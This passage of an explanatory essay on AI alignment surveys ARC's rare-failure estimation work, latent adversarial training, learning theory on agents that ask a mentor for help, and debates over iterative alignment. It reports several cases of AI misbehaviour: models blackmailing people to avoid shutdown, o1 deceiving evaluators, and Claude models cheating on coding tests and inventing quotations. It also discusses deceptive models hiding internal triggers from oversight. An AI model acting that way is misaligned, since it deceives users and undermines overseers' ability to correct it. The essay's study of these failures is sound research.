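A Gaussian approximation can be tolerable for a neuron's typical outputs but badly underestimate the probability of rare ones. Suppose a neuron's input follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The neuron replaces negative values with zero, as many do, and an output above 4 counts as a catastrophe. The true probability of a catastrophe is about 1 in 32,000. The output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, and a Gaussian with those values puts the probability at about 1 in 3 billion, some 90,000 times too low.

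ARC's other method describes a layer as a sum of features. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, with its own distribution of strengths that is independent of the others. The algorithm uses the features of one layer to learn those of the next. It calculates how well the new features fit mathematically instead of measuring the fit on examples, so in principle it can account for events that no sample would contain. But this measure is an average, so a "lethality" feature that matters only in very rare cases barely changes it. Average-case training has the same weakness, which the method was meant to fix. ARC listed finding a better measure as an open question.

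It also described two deeper problems. Working layer by layer keeps no record of how each layer produced its numbers. Imagine a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input in one layer, computes the same function again in the next, and outputs 1 if the answers agree. The answers always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%, but the procedure treats them as separate coin flips and estimates 50%. Modelling all the layers together would fix this but create the second problem. If the modelled activations must all come from some real input, the algorithm can report a positive risk only by finding a catastrophic input, which is the task it was meant to avoid. If they can include impossible combinations, the algorithm will wrongly predict that a network that checks its own calculations sometimes fails those checks. ARC suggested tracking summary statistics, such as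 averages and correlations, without committing to any complete distribution.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 ARC reported that its methods had not yet beaten baselines based on importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the failure is more common and corrects for the difference. Hilton later described the experiments, which used language models with one to four layers and about a million parameters. As a harmless stand-in for catastrophe, the researchers used cases where the model ranked one chosen word fragment, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. They picked fragments for which this happened with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and established the true probabilities by running each model a billion times. The estimation methods could use only as much computation as about 100,000 runs.

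ARC's best method for using the model's internals split the final internal state from each run into two pieces and recombined pieces from different runs. With 100,000 runs, this gives 10 billion combinations, and a sorting trick makes it possible to check them with little computation. The method did clearly better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. Hilton conceded that it used only the last layer, whereas the methods ARC hopes for would use the whole network.

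ARC then moved to simpler problems with a clearer standard of success. *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, which holds that any network should have an explanation of its structure, about as long as the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same computation. The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined but which roughly means that it never assumes unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour it has seen. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, someone relying on sampling would conclude that it probably always does. A mechanistic algorithm with no other information updates its estimate only for those hundred inputs and keeps its original guess for the rest. This restriction matters because a deceptive system's test results do not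 represent the rest of its behaviour, though it seems unreasonable for most other purposes.

A method that matches sampling in the worst case is supposed to do much better where there is structure to exploit. Suppose a detector fires only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, which multiply to 10^−18. Sampling the combined event directly would take about 10^18 samples.

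In May 2026, ARC achieved its goal for multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of layers) with random weights and Gaussian inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the algorithm, which extends the Gaussian method by tracking some of the ways activations depart from a Gaussian. For wide enough networks, it needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the width. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes reached the same error as sampling with under a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage was greater for rare events. With the computation that sampling uses for N runs, it sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, where sampling is useless. However, it often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not tuned it for real hardware.

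These results are impressive within their scope, but the method was compared with plain sampling, so they do not overturn the 2024 result on language models. The networks also had random weights, so they had not learned anything, including how to deceive. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, lists very deep networks, narrow networks, trained networks and real input data as open problems. In a trained network, particular departures from a Gaussian can become much more important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track.

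ARC hopes to record each piece of a network's structure as training adds it, because the finished model might be impossible to analyse. In ARC's 2026 overview, one of its researchers explains that most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading the code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights could end up like that. The researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find one it does understand would be "a huge red flag".

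Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and expects that if it fails, this may well become clear within 6 to 12 months. He defends the work as the best backup in case ordinary alignment methods stop working.

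### Realistic distributions and hidden correlations

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, doubts that even a good estimator would help much. In *Low Probability Estimation*, written in 2025 before the result on random networks, he argues that proposing the distributions may be very hard. The adversary has to describe a complicated distribution of realistic-looking samples and guess that the model might misbehave somewhere in it, without being able to give an example.

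The RSA example shows how much the form of the description matters. If the adversary offers records that contain random numbers of the right length, the chance that one of them is a true factor is below one in 10^300. Even a perfect estimator would report a risk no larger than that, and the training signal would be too small to distinguish from noise. Hubinger's pseudo-input avoids this by specifying that the factors are present, but then the judge must reason about records that nobody can sample. Hilton suggests that an estimator might one day accept such implicit descriptions directly. ARC acknowledges that its simple methods do not handle this case, and hopes eventually to account for any information the AI itself has about the inputs it will meet.

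Matolcsi also objects to multiplying probabilities. Suppose analysis shows that a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three occurring together is (2/10,000)^3, or eight in a trillion. If the same two prompts have all three properties, the probability is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on the people who write the prompts, so studying the network may not reveal it.

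ARC replied that it does not need to know more about such correlations than the model does. Matolcsi thought this was reasonable, but after a year at ARC he still could not explain what it means for a model to "know" a probability in this sense. More recently, ARC has proposed learning about the inputs from ordinary samples and using mechanistic analysis only on the model. Its reason is that training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, while nobody has shaped the world to do that, except where someone deliberately tampers with data. ARC has spent little time on this approach so far.

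Another danger of training against an estimate is that the model may learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer. Training can exploit errors that would be harmless if the estimate were only reported. Matolcsi still saw promise in using much simpler estimators as a training signal, even if nobody could take their numbers literally. He was far more pessimistic about precise estimates for large models. He asked readers to imagine giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and estimating the chance that it replies with at least 100 words ending in a threat to kill the user. He considered a reliable estimate impossible because there are so many unlikely ways to reach that ending.

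### Editing the model's activations

Latent adversarial training does not require anyone to describe a situation in which the model fails. The adversary changes the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The altered internal state serves as a pseudo-input, standing in for a real input that might have produced it, though there may be no such input.

The essay *Latent Adversarial Training* calls the model the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. Each round of training has three steps:

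1. The Agent processes an ordinary input, which produces activations in every layer.
2. The Surgeon searches for a change to those activations that makes the Agent perform as badly as possible, for example by following the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each activation.
3. Training updates the Agent to behave well in spite of the change.

The Surgeon can trigger the failure without the factors of RSA-2048 if the pharmacy machine has an internal switch that turns on when they appear. The Surgeon only has to find the switch and turn it on while the machine reads an ordinary record. The lethal dose then shows up in training, where developers can penalise it. This is much more practical than estimating tiny probabilities, and researchers have tried it on language models. Their results bear on whether adversarial training removes rare failures in general.

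A Surgeon with complete freedom can always make the Agent fail. For example, it can make a language model produce the word "kill" by pushing the last layer's activations towards that word, but this is not evidence of how the model behaves on real inputs. Training against such edits would punish a harmless model as much as a dangerous one, which would violate Christiano's first requirement. The essay therefore suggests keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. Developers could start with tight limits and loosen them as the Agent improves.

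One reader pointed out that tight limits on the Surgeon's changes may keep it from finding the switch. The activation that registers the factors could be near zero on every ordinary input and enormous when the factors appear, so a small change would not trigger it. The Surgeon would then have to make small changes earlier in the network that add up to a large one, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the total size of the changes, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones.

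Others worried that training might teach the Agent to keep its switches where this Surgeon cannot find them, which would lower the loss without removing the danger. The essay's hope is that early deception will take a simple form, in which a part that detects training is connected to a switch, and that the Surgeon will find it before it becomes harder to find. The essay concedes that the method cannot make a model safe once it has become robustly deceptive.

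## The view that a learner can avoid catastrophe through caution and by asking for help

In adversarial training, a system still learns from failures, although they occur in a simulation, in a description or inside the network. Several learning theorists have asked whether a learner could avoid catastrophes without failing at all, as people routinely do. A trainee pharmacist, for example, can ask a senior colleague which doses are lethal instead of finding out by dispensing them. The theorists want an AI system to act alone in familiar situations and otherwise to ask a mentor or do nothing, and they have proved that this is safe under certain conditions.

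### Why standard guarantees allow disasters

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any mistake. In the simplest models, actions have no lasting effect on the world. In reinforcement learning, theorists usually assume either that every action is reversible or that someone resets the agent at the start of each episode. A learner can then try everything and keep what works, which is roughly what most algorithms with proven guarantees do.

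Without such assumptions, better methods of trial and error will not help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. In one possible world, action *a* earns a point at every step, while action *b* leads to a trap, a state that earns nothing forever. In another, the effects are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by acting, so any rule it follows will do badly in at least one of them.

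An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. To guarantee this, the agent has to keep trying everything, because any untried course of action might turn out to be better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that every event such an agent could cause will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for it to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent that can act freely in the real world can nearly always find a way to destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that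 found one could stop exploring.

Under the definition of optimality, an agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from inside the trap. Real agents aren't guaranteed to be optimal and explore far less, so the theorem doesn't predict that they will destroy themselves. It does mean that theorists who want an agent to survive in a dangerous world must give up on guaranteed optimality. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from the result. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control approaches zero.

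### Multiplying instead of adding

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the learner sees an input in each of T rounds and either chooses an action or queries the mentor, who then shows what they would do. The payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened already. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which, by the chain rule of probability, is the probability of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe.

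Ordinary learning theory adds up payoffs, which makes small risks look harmless. A system with a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe at every step has an average payoff of 0.99999 out of a possible 1, but its chance of surviving a million steps is 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 0.005%.

The usual standard for a good learner, which Christiano's low-stakes bound also uses, fails in the same way. If total regret over T steps grows like √T and consists of catastrophe risk, we should expect about 1,000 catastrophes in a million steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's, and require it to approach zero as T grows.

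The learner never sees its payoffs. In the real world, people can observe whether a catastrophe happened, but not that an action had a 0.3% chance of causing one. The learner's only information about safety comes from watching what the mentor does when the learner asks for help.

### When a few questions are enough

In general, if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of decisions T, so that the learner asks about a shrinking share of its decisions, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that the learner almost certainly fails to survive, even though the mentor certainly would.

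The proof divides the possible inputs, the numbers from 0 to 1, into many small sections. Each section has its own correct action, and a query in one section gives no information about any other. The wrong action carries a small risk of catastrophe that is highest in the middle of the section and zero at the edges. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and the risk in the middle of each section is one in 20,000. At least 90% of sections never receive a query, so the learner has to guess there. It guesses wrong about half the time and takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of one in 40,000. The chance of surviving them all is about 0.001%. Knowing every input in advance wouldn't help, because the learner would still not know which actions were correct.

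Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by adding two assumptions. The first, which they call local generalization, is that lessons carry over between similar inputs. If the mentor's action is safe for one input, using it on a nearby input adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them, where L is a constant. A pharmacist who approves 5 mg for a patient weighing 70 kg would presumably approve it for one weighing 71 kg.

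The other assumption is that the mentor's policy is learnable in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. Theorists measure learnability with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which a class of rules can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "dispense any dose below some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule refuses the smaller of two doses and dispenses the larger. In the impossibility proof, any action can be the correct one in each section, so the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

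A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are reasonably spread out. If an opponent can choose every input exactly, Plaut and colleagues need the stricter condition that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. Even the cutoff rules do not meet this requirement, because the opponent can keep choosing doses between the largest known to be safe and the smallest known to be dangerous.

With these assumptions, both the learner's regret and the share of decisions on which it asks for help go to zero as T grows. Both assumptions are needed. The impossibility proof shows that local generalization isn't enough when the policy class is too complicated, and Plaut and colleagues also show that a simple class isn't enough without some assumption like local generalization.

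### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Their algorithm starts with a list of policies that the mentor might be following, and gives each one a weight. In each round, it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it queries the mentor whatever the input is, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks up the action that this policy proposes.
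3. It searches its earlier queries for similar inputs on which the mentor took that same action. If the nearest one is too far away, it asks the mentor.
4. If there is one close enough, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit the number of wrong actions, and the distance check limits the risk of each one. Suppose one number describes each input and the run lasts a million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner asks for help in about 10% of rounds and makes about 100 wrong actions, each adding a risk of about one in 10,000, for a total added risk of about 1%. The algorithm needs to know the length of the run beforehand, because it uses a stricter distance check in longer runs. A longer run can therefore have a lower total risk, even though risk only accumulates within a run.

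The bounds get much worse as the number of quantities needed to describe an input increases. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Quantities needed to describe an input | Added risk over 1 million rounds | Share of rounds with a query | Rounds needed for 1% added risk and 10% queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10^6 |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 10^10 |
| 5 | 28% | 53% | 10^22 |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 10^42 |

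These are upper limits, and real performance could be much better. But a camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the theorem gives a robot no practical assurance unless a much shorter description captures everything relevant to safety. The results show that safe learning of this kind is possible in principle, but not yet that it is practical.

### Worlds without a way back

In that model, the learner only has to avoid catastrophe, and its actions don't determine which situations come next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward, is never reset, and may be unable to return to earlier states. There can be infinitely many states. Regret is now the gap in total reward between the agent and a mentor who starts from the same state and acts in a separate run. If the mentor reaches a good state and the agent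 falls into a trap, regret grows with every step the agent spends there.

The proof shows that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor here. Very roughly, an agent that makes few dangerous departures from the mentor's behaviour will probably end up in states as good as the mentor's. If a departure leads somewhere worse, the agent can lose at most one point per step for the rest of the run. Regret is therefore at most T + 1 times the total catastrophe risk, and since that risk goes to zero, the average loss per step does too.

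The paper describes this as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded world without resets, but it also states that the algorithm is not ready for use. When ten quantities describe each state, the bound after a million steps allows the agent to lose about half of the available reward and to ask for help about half the time. The agent must also measure perfectly how far its current state is from earlier ones, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly.

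### Doing nothing instead of asking

A mentor may not be available, and providing a human supervisor for every deployed system could become impractical. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0. Acting means following an existing policy, which can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

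Caution is provably necessary when very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, because a learner that always acts in the first round can then have an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms run this risk because they begin by trying every option once. Caution isn't always sufficient, though. If every input is extremely unfamiliar, the learner has no safe way to find out whether acting would be beneficial, and no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

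The algorithm defines a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius that grows slowly with the length of the run (about 14 units for a million rounds). It always abstains outside this region. Inside, it divides situations into small cells and acts in each cell until it has enough evidence that acting there does harm. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret goes to zero.

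This learner learns by trial and error only where the worst error is tolerable. In the model, a loss counts as catastrophic only relative to the length of the run, so a long enough run can make up for any single loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this limitation, which means their guarantee doesn't cover irreparable harm. Like the learner in *Online Learning 3*, theirs needs an option that is always safe.

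### Learners that assume the worst

Other theorists give the learner a set of hypotheses about the world and have it update their probabilities as evidence comes in. Kosoy's learner can delegate any action to an advisor, who never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of choosing the best action in every state. The learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the current probabilities, and works out the best action if that hypothesis is true. It takes the action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the advisor might take it too, and otherwise it delegates.

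This learner can become much better than its advisor, because it only needs to see that an action is safe and can then work out which safe action is best. If constant factors are ignored, Kosoy's bounds for a run of about a million steps limit the loss to about 3% of the possible reward and the number of delegations to around 30. But the constants grow with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply both figures by at least 1,000. The bound on the loss then exceeds the total possible reward, which makes it useless for a run of that length. The proof also requires a finite number of states.

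In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter drop the limit on states and allow infinitely many hypotheses. Their agent collects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models. At each step, it estimates the value the mentor would achieve, and the more this exceeds its own worst-case value, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. It always defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

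They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. In the case of the maintenance agent on the power network, the true model of the world has a twin that is identical until somebody disables the protective relays, after which reward is zero forever. Until then, no observation can count against the twin. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the twin in its set of models, disabling the relays has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks for help. The same argument works for catastrophes that nobody has thought of, because nobody has to tell the agent about the twin.

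The probability that the agent breaks such a precedent is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's initial probability. If the twin starts at one in a billion, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be within one part in 100 billion of certainty. Complicated catastrophes usually have less probable twins, so the protection against them is weaker. The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent this pessimistic would avoid being the first to cure a disease.

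Even so, the agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and another worth half a point, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. The main obstacle is computation, because nobody can run this agent except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter hope that better approximations to Bayesian reasoning will make it practical.

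### Whether current systems ask

All of these learners ask for help because their designers wrote the rule for asking into the algorithm. Neural networks have to learn to do this in training, or somebody has to add the behavior afterwards.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested the simplest version, in which an agent asks for help when it is unsure which action to take. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The agent trained on a video game called CoinRun, then played a modified version in which it could ask a stronger agent for help. Asking always improved the results, even when the agent asked very rarely. But it sometimes asked repeatedly only after it had already made a mistake, which would be too late if the mistake were a catastrophe. An agent can be confident and wrong,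 so uncertainty about actions is a poor substitute for noticing that a situation is unfamiliar. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) turned the problem into a benchmark and made it harder by giving agents no contact with the expert during training.

Language models can similarly fail to act on their uncertainty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer or skip exam questions, with one point for a right answer, none for skipping and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only if the model is more than 99% confident. The models, mostly from 2025, almost never skipped a question, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-5 mini reported an average confidence of 67% but answered nearly every question. Telling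 models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold from outside, skipping any question on which the model's stated confidence was too low. This reduced all ten models' losses on that exam, and cut GPT-5 mini's by more than 80%. At high penalties, though, all the models still had negative average scores, worse than the zero they would have scored by skipping every question. Such a rule can't prevent errors on questions where the model reports high confidence.

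Results with agents that use tools are more encouraging. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, ran 12 models through 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and risky tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks. Another model rated the agents' safety from 0 to 3. Telling agents that they could quit a task raised the average score by 0.17. Telling them that they must quit if, for example, they couldn't rule out negative consequences raised it by 0.40, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, and it quit 72% of the tasks. The smallest Llama model never quit under the same instructions, and its safety score fell slightly.

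Merely offering the option to quit had a weak effect, which the researchers attribute to a "compulsion to act". Their tasks were designed to be dangerous, so quitting most of them sacrificed little usefulness, but an assistant that abandoned 72% of ordinary requests would be useless. The improvement is also an average over common mistakes, so it provides little evidence about one-in-a-million failures.

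### Mentors who know less than the learner

A mentor can remain useful even when the learner is more capable, because the mentor only has to act safely. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might never stumble into a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would fail to recognise the danger. Supervisors who watch an agent and block dangerous actions have the harder job of recognising the danger, as do safety critics that learn from their judgements. A pharmacist who couldn't follow an AI system's argument for a new drug combination could still decline to dispense it.

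Asking a mentor for help doesn't work when the mentor doesn't know what to do either. Suppose an AI system has half-rebuilt the control software of a power network in a way that no engineer understands. When it asks what to do next, the engineers may not know a safe action, and stopping may be dangerous too. Plaut and colleagues measure the learner only against its mentor, and a guarantee of doing nearly as well as the mentor is of little use if the mentor can't act safely. They think people should perhaps avoid high-stakes applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

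A weak mentor also limits what the learner can achieve. The learners that Plaut and colleagues study are guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance. Kosoy's learner can do better, but only if the advisor sometimes takes the best action, and the bounds get worse as the probability of this falls. If no human would think of the best action, that probability is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. Developers who want superhuman results will therefore be tempted to let the system try unprecedented actions, where these methods offer the least protection.

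A more capable system should be better at judging similarity, for example by noticing that 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray call for different treatment. But it will also have more options that resemble nothing its mentor has done, and people may be unable to check its judgement that a situation is familiar.

The assumption that the learner will ask when it should is the most fragile. A more capable system may well be better at knowing when it needs help, but the theorems fail if the system has aims that asking would frustrate. A deceptively aligned system could recognise an unfamiliar situation, see an opportunity in it and not ask. Cohen and Hutter's agent has an advantage here because its caution comes from how it values outcomes, not from a separate rule that it might prefer to evade. They prove that causing an unprecedented event probably won't help a sufficiently pessimistic agent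 get reward. Nobody yet knows how to train a neural network to reliably choose its actions this way.

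## The view that smaller failures will teach enough

Optimistic researchers expect AI systems to fail many times in smaller ways, and they expect developers to learn enough from these failures to prevent an AI takeover. They agree that nobody could learn from a takeover itself, but they expect weaker systems to fail in related ways first, while people can survive the failures and study them. They also expect good behaviour to carry over from situations people can check to those they can't.

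Christiano defended much of this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He also thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but changes the scientific problem much less, because researchers can still build toy models of the failures they fear and see which remedies work.

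The argument has five steps, all of them at least partly empirical.

| Step | What evidence can support it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous tendencies appear in systems too weak to do great harm | Experiments and experience with current systems |
| These early failures resemble the decisive ones | Comparisons between weaker and stronger systems, though none yet with a system able to take over |
| Researchers can test remedies on weaker systems | Experiments |
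| Earlier AI systems help people study and check later ones | Experiments at current levels of ability, and forecasts beyond them |
| Abilities and deployment advance gradually | The record so far, plus forecasts about technology and company behaviour |

### Studying the failures early

In a comment on Christiano's post, Sam Marks suggested that AI systems may behave deceptively before they can do so competently, "giving us some chances to iterate". Christiano adds that training works against systems that hide their abilities, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things and gradient descent selects against any system that holds back. He argues that people will have seen an AI do something slightly less impressive before anyone has one that can design molecular machines.

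This argument is stronger for hidden abilities than for hidden aims, since a deceptively aligned system would also try to perform well in training. Christiano thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. If they solve it, they can study the problems that come after it. If they don't, they may never notice those later problems, but the deception alone would have been enough to make them fail.

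In December 2022 Christiano discussed the point with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment. Alfour thought feedback on alignment research would be hard to get because its central concepts are abstract and people are bad at breaking them into pieces they can measure. Christiano replied that researchers could almost certainly reproduce reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether a remedy worked, in a way that should also apply to an AI coup. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, but put the chance that researchers could study it this way at over 50% if it turns out to be a real problem.

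He also recommended choosing safety methods whose parts researchers can test early. If a method depends on understanding a model's internals, they can test their understanding on models that aren't yet dangerous. If it depends on a model being unable to tell artificial tests from real use, they can check that too. Developers should avoid methods that have a particular reason to fail just when systems become capable of catastrophe. This advice is useful whether or not the rest of the argument holds, because it lets researchers start testing part of a vague worry about the future.

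### Help from earlier systems

Christiano expects that before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, it will speed up alignment research by suggesting ideas, finding faults in them and proposing changes. He also thinks that in almost every field of research, checking an answer is much easier than producing one, so people should be able to use work they couldn't have done themselves.

Alfour tested the idea with a thought experiment. A planning AI proposes actions, and humans helped by a supervising AI can judge their consequences up to a day ahead. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and proposes something that looks harmless today but ends in disaster, and the supervisors approve it. Christiano asked why only the planner would acquire this foresight. In his scheme, the planner and the supervisor are parts of the same network and see the same data, so whatever improves one should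 also improve the other. The remaining danger is that the planner may use implicit knowledge that the supervisor doesn't use when it answers questions. Christiano's own research was about that problem, and his reply didn't treat it as solved.

Christiano also rejects Yudkowsky's assumption that good behaviour must survive one enormous jump from weak to strong AI. Developers can keep training as capability rises, so each new system has to generalise only a little beyond the last. Christiano still expects this gradual progress to be fast, with perhaps a few years between weak and very strong AI, and thinks the wider transformation of the world could take only months.

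### Corrections from one release to the next

Companies have since tried this approach on their own products. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, described the results in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. Developers had begun using much more reinforcement learning, which some researchers feared would produce deceptive agents with goals of their own. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, and most models of that generation would readily blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote a worried internal memo about these first results, which he now says "didn't age well".

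Anthropic measures progress with automated auditing:

1. Researchers give an auditing AI a scenario, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web or a model that will be shut down unless it harms people.
2. The auditor tries to make the model misbehave.
3. A separate AI judges the resulting transcript.

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Leike mainly concludes that simple remedies work well. To stop models from doing things like blackmailing people, Anthropic added some examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning tasks and artificial data for the reward model. The rate of such behaviour in its tests fell to almost zero.

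Models might have scored better only because they had learned to recognise tests. Anthropic found a training dataset that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect a test, and removed it. The model then suspected tests less and was also less misaligned, so Leike thinks suspicion explains only a minor part of the improvement. He calls the audit very imperfect, though. It can find only misbehaviour that the auditor provokes and the judge recognises.

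Releasing models in stages lets companies repeat this cycle. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were highly deceptive, Anthropic fixed most of the problem before release, and the next models followed within months. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), this steady progress has weakened researchers' expectation that alignment must work the first time.

### Two stronger kinds of optimism

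Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood Research, thinks existing methods will probably be enough. Transformer reports that he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default*, published a month earlier, he answers the objection that current models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He argues that they are also too weak to hide their plans in their written step-by-step reasoning, and that nobody has seen takeover plans there. If models have never made such plans, he sees no reason they would suddenly start. He expects each aligned model to help align the next, which for most of its training will be less capable than its supervisor.

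Several readers disputed his description of current models as honest. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long scanned document and received invented ones that looked like exactly what he wanted. A developer working on ChatGPT offered to pass on the example, but the reader thought that patching one case would probably only hide the general tendency. The developer agreed that patches wouldn't produce complete honesty, which he called a longer-term effort. Another reader pointed to Anthropic's own tests, in which Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even when told to report that a task was impossible. Failures can therefore remain common on one measure after nearly disappearing on another.

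David Dalrymple, then a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, became optimistic mainly because he thinks good behaviour generalises. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. In the interview *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions in davidad's understanding*, he told Vals that he grew more worried after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Se-dol, because he realised AI might become strategically powerful without becoming wise. But developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing before training them to pursue goals. He believes this teaches the models roughly what goodness is, and that further training can move them closer to it. He also takes encouragement from experiments in which narrow training changes a model's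 behaviour broadly, though most of them involve bad behaviour.

Alfour challenged Dalrymple in *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a dialogue from the same month. He found Claude Opus very deceptive in conversation and when writing code, and said nobody had meaningful data on what it would do with more power. He also thought failures became harder to notice as models got better at satisfying human judges. Dalrymple agreed that models often deceive their users, and attributed this partly to reinforcement learning on coding tasks. He conceded that his evidence came from the models' apparent sense of morality, not from seeing them use power well.

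By mid-2026 Dalrymple put the risk below 5%. According to the AI-written introduction to *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview with him on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he considered two of Anthropic's intermediate models steps in the wrong direction and a later one back on track. He bases much of his confidence on long conversations with models, and says he cannot transfer this evidence to anyone else. The introduction also notes that a model would give the answers that impress him whether it had learned to be good or only imitated wise people. His judgement may be sound, but other people have little way to check it.

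### Why others say the problem is unsolved

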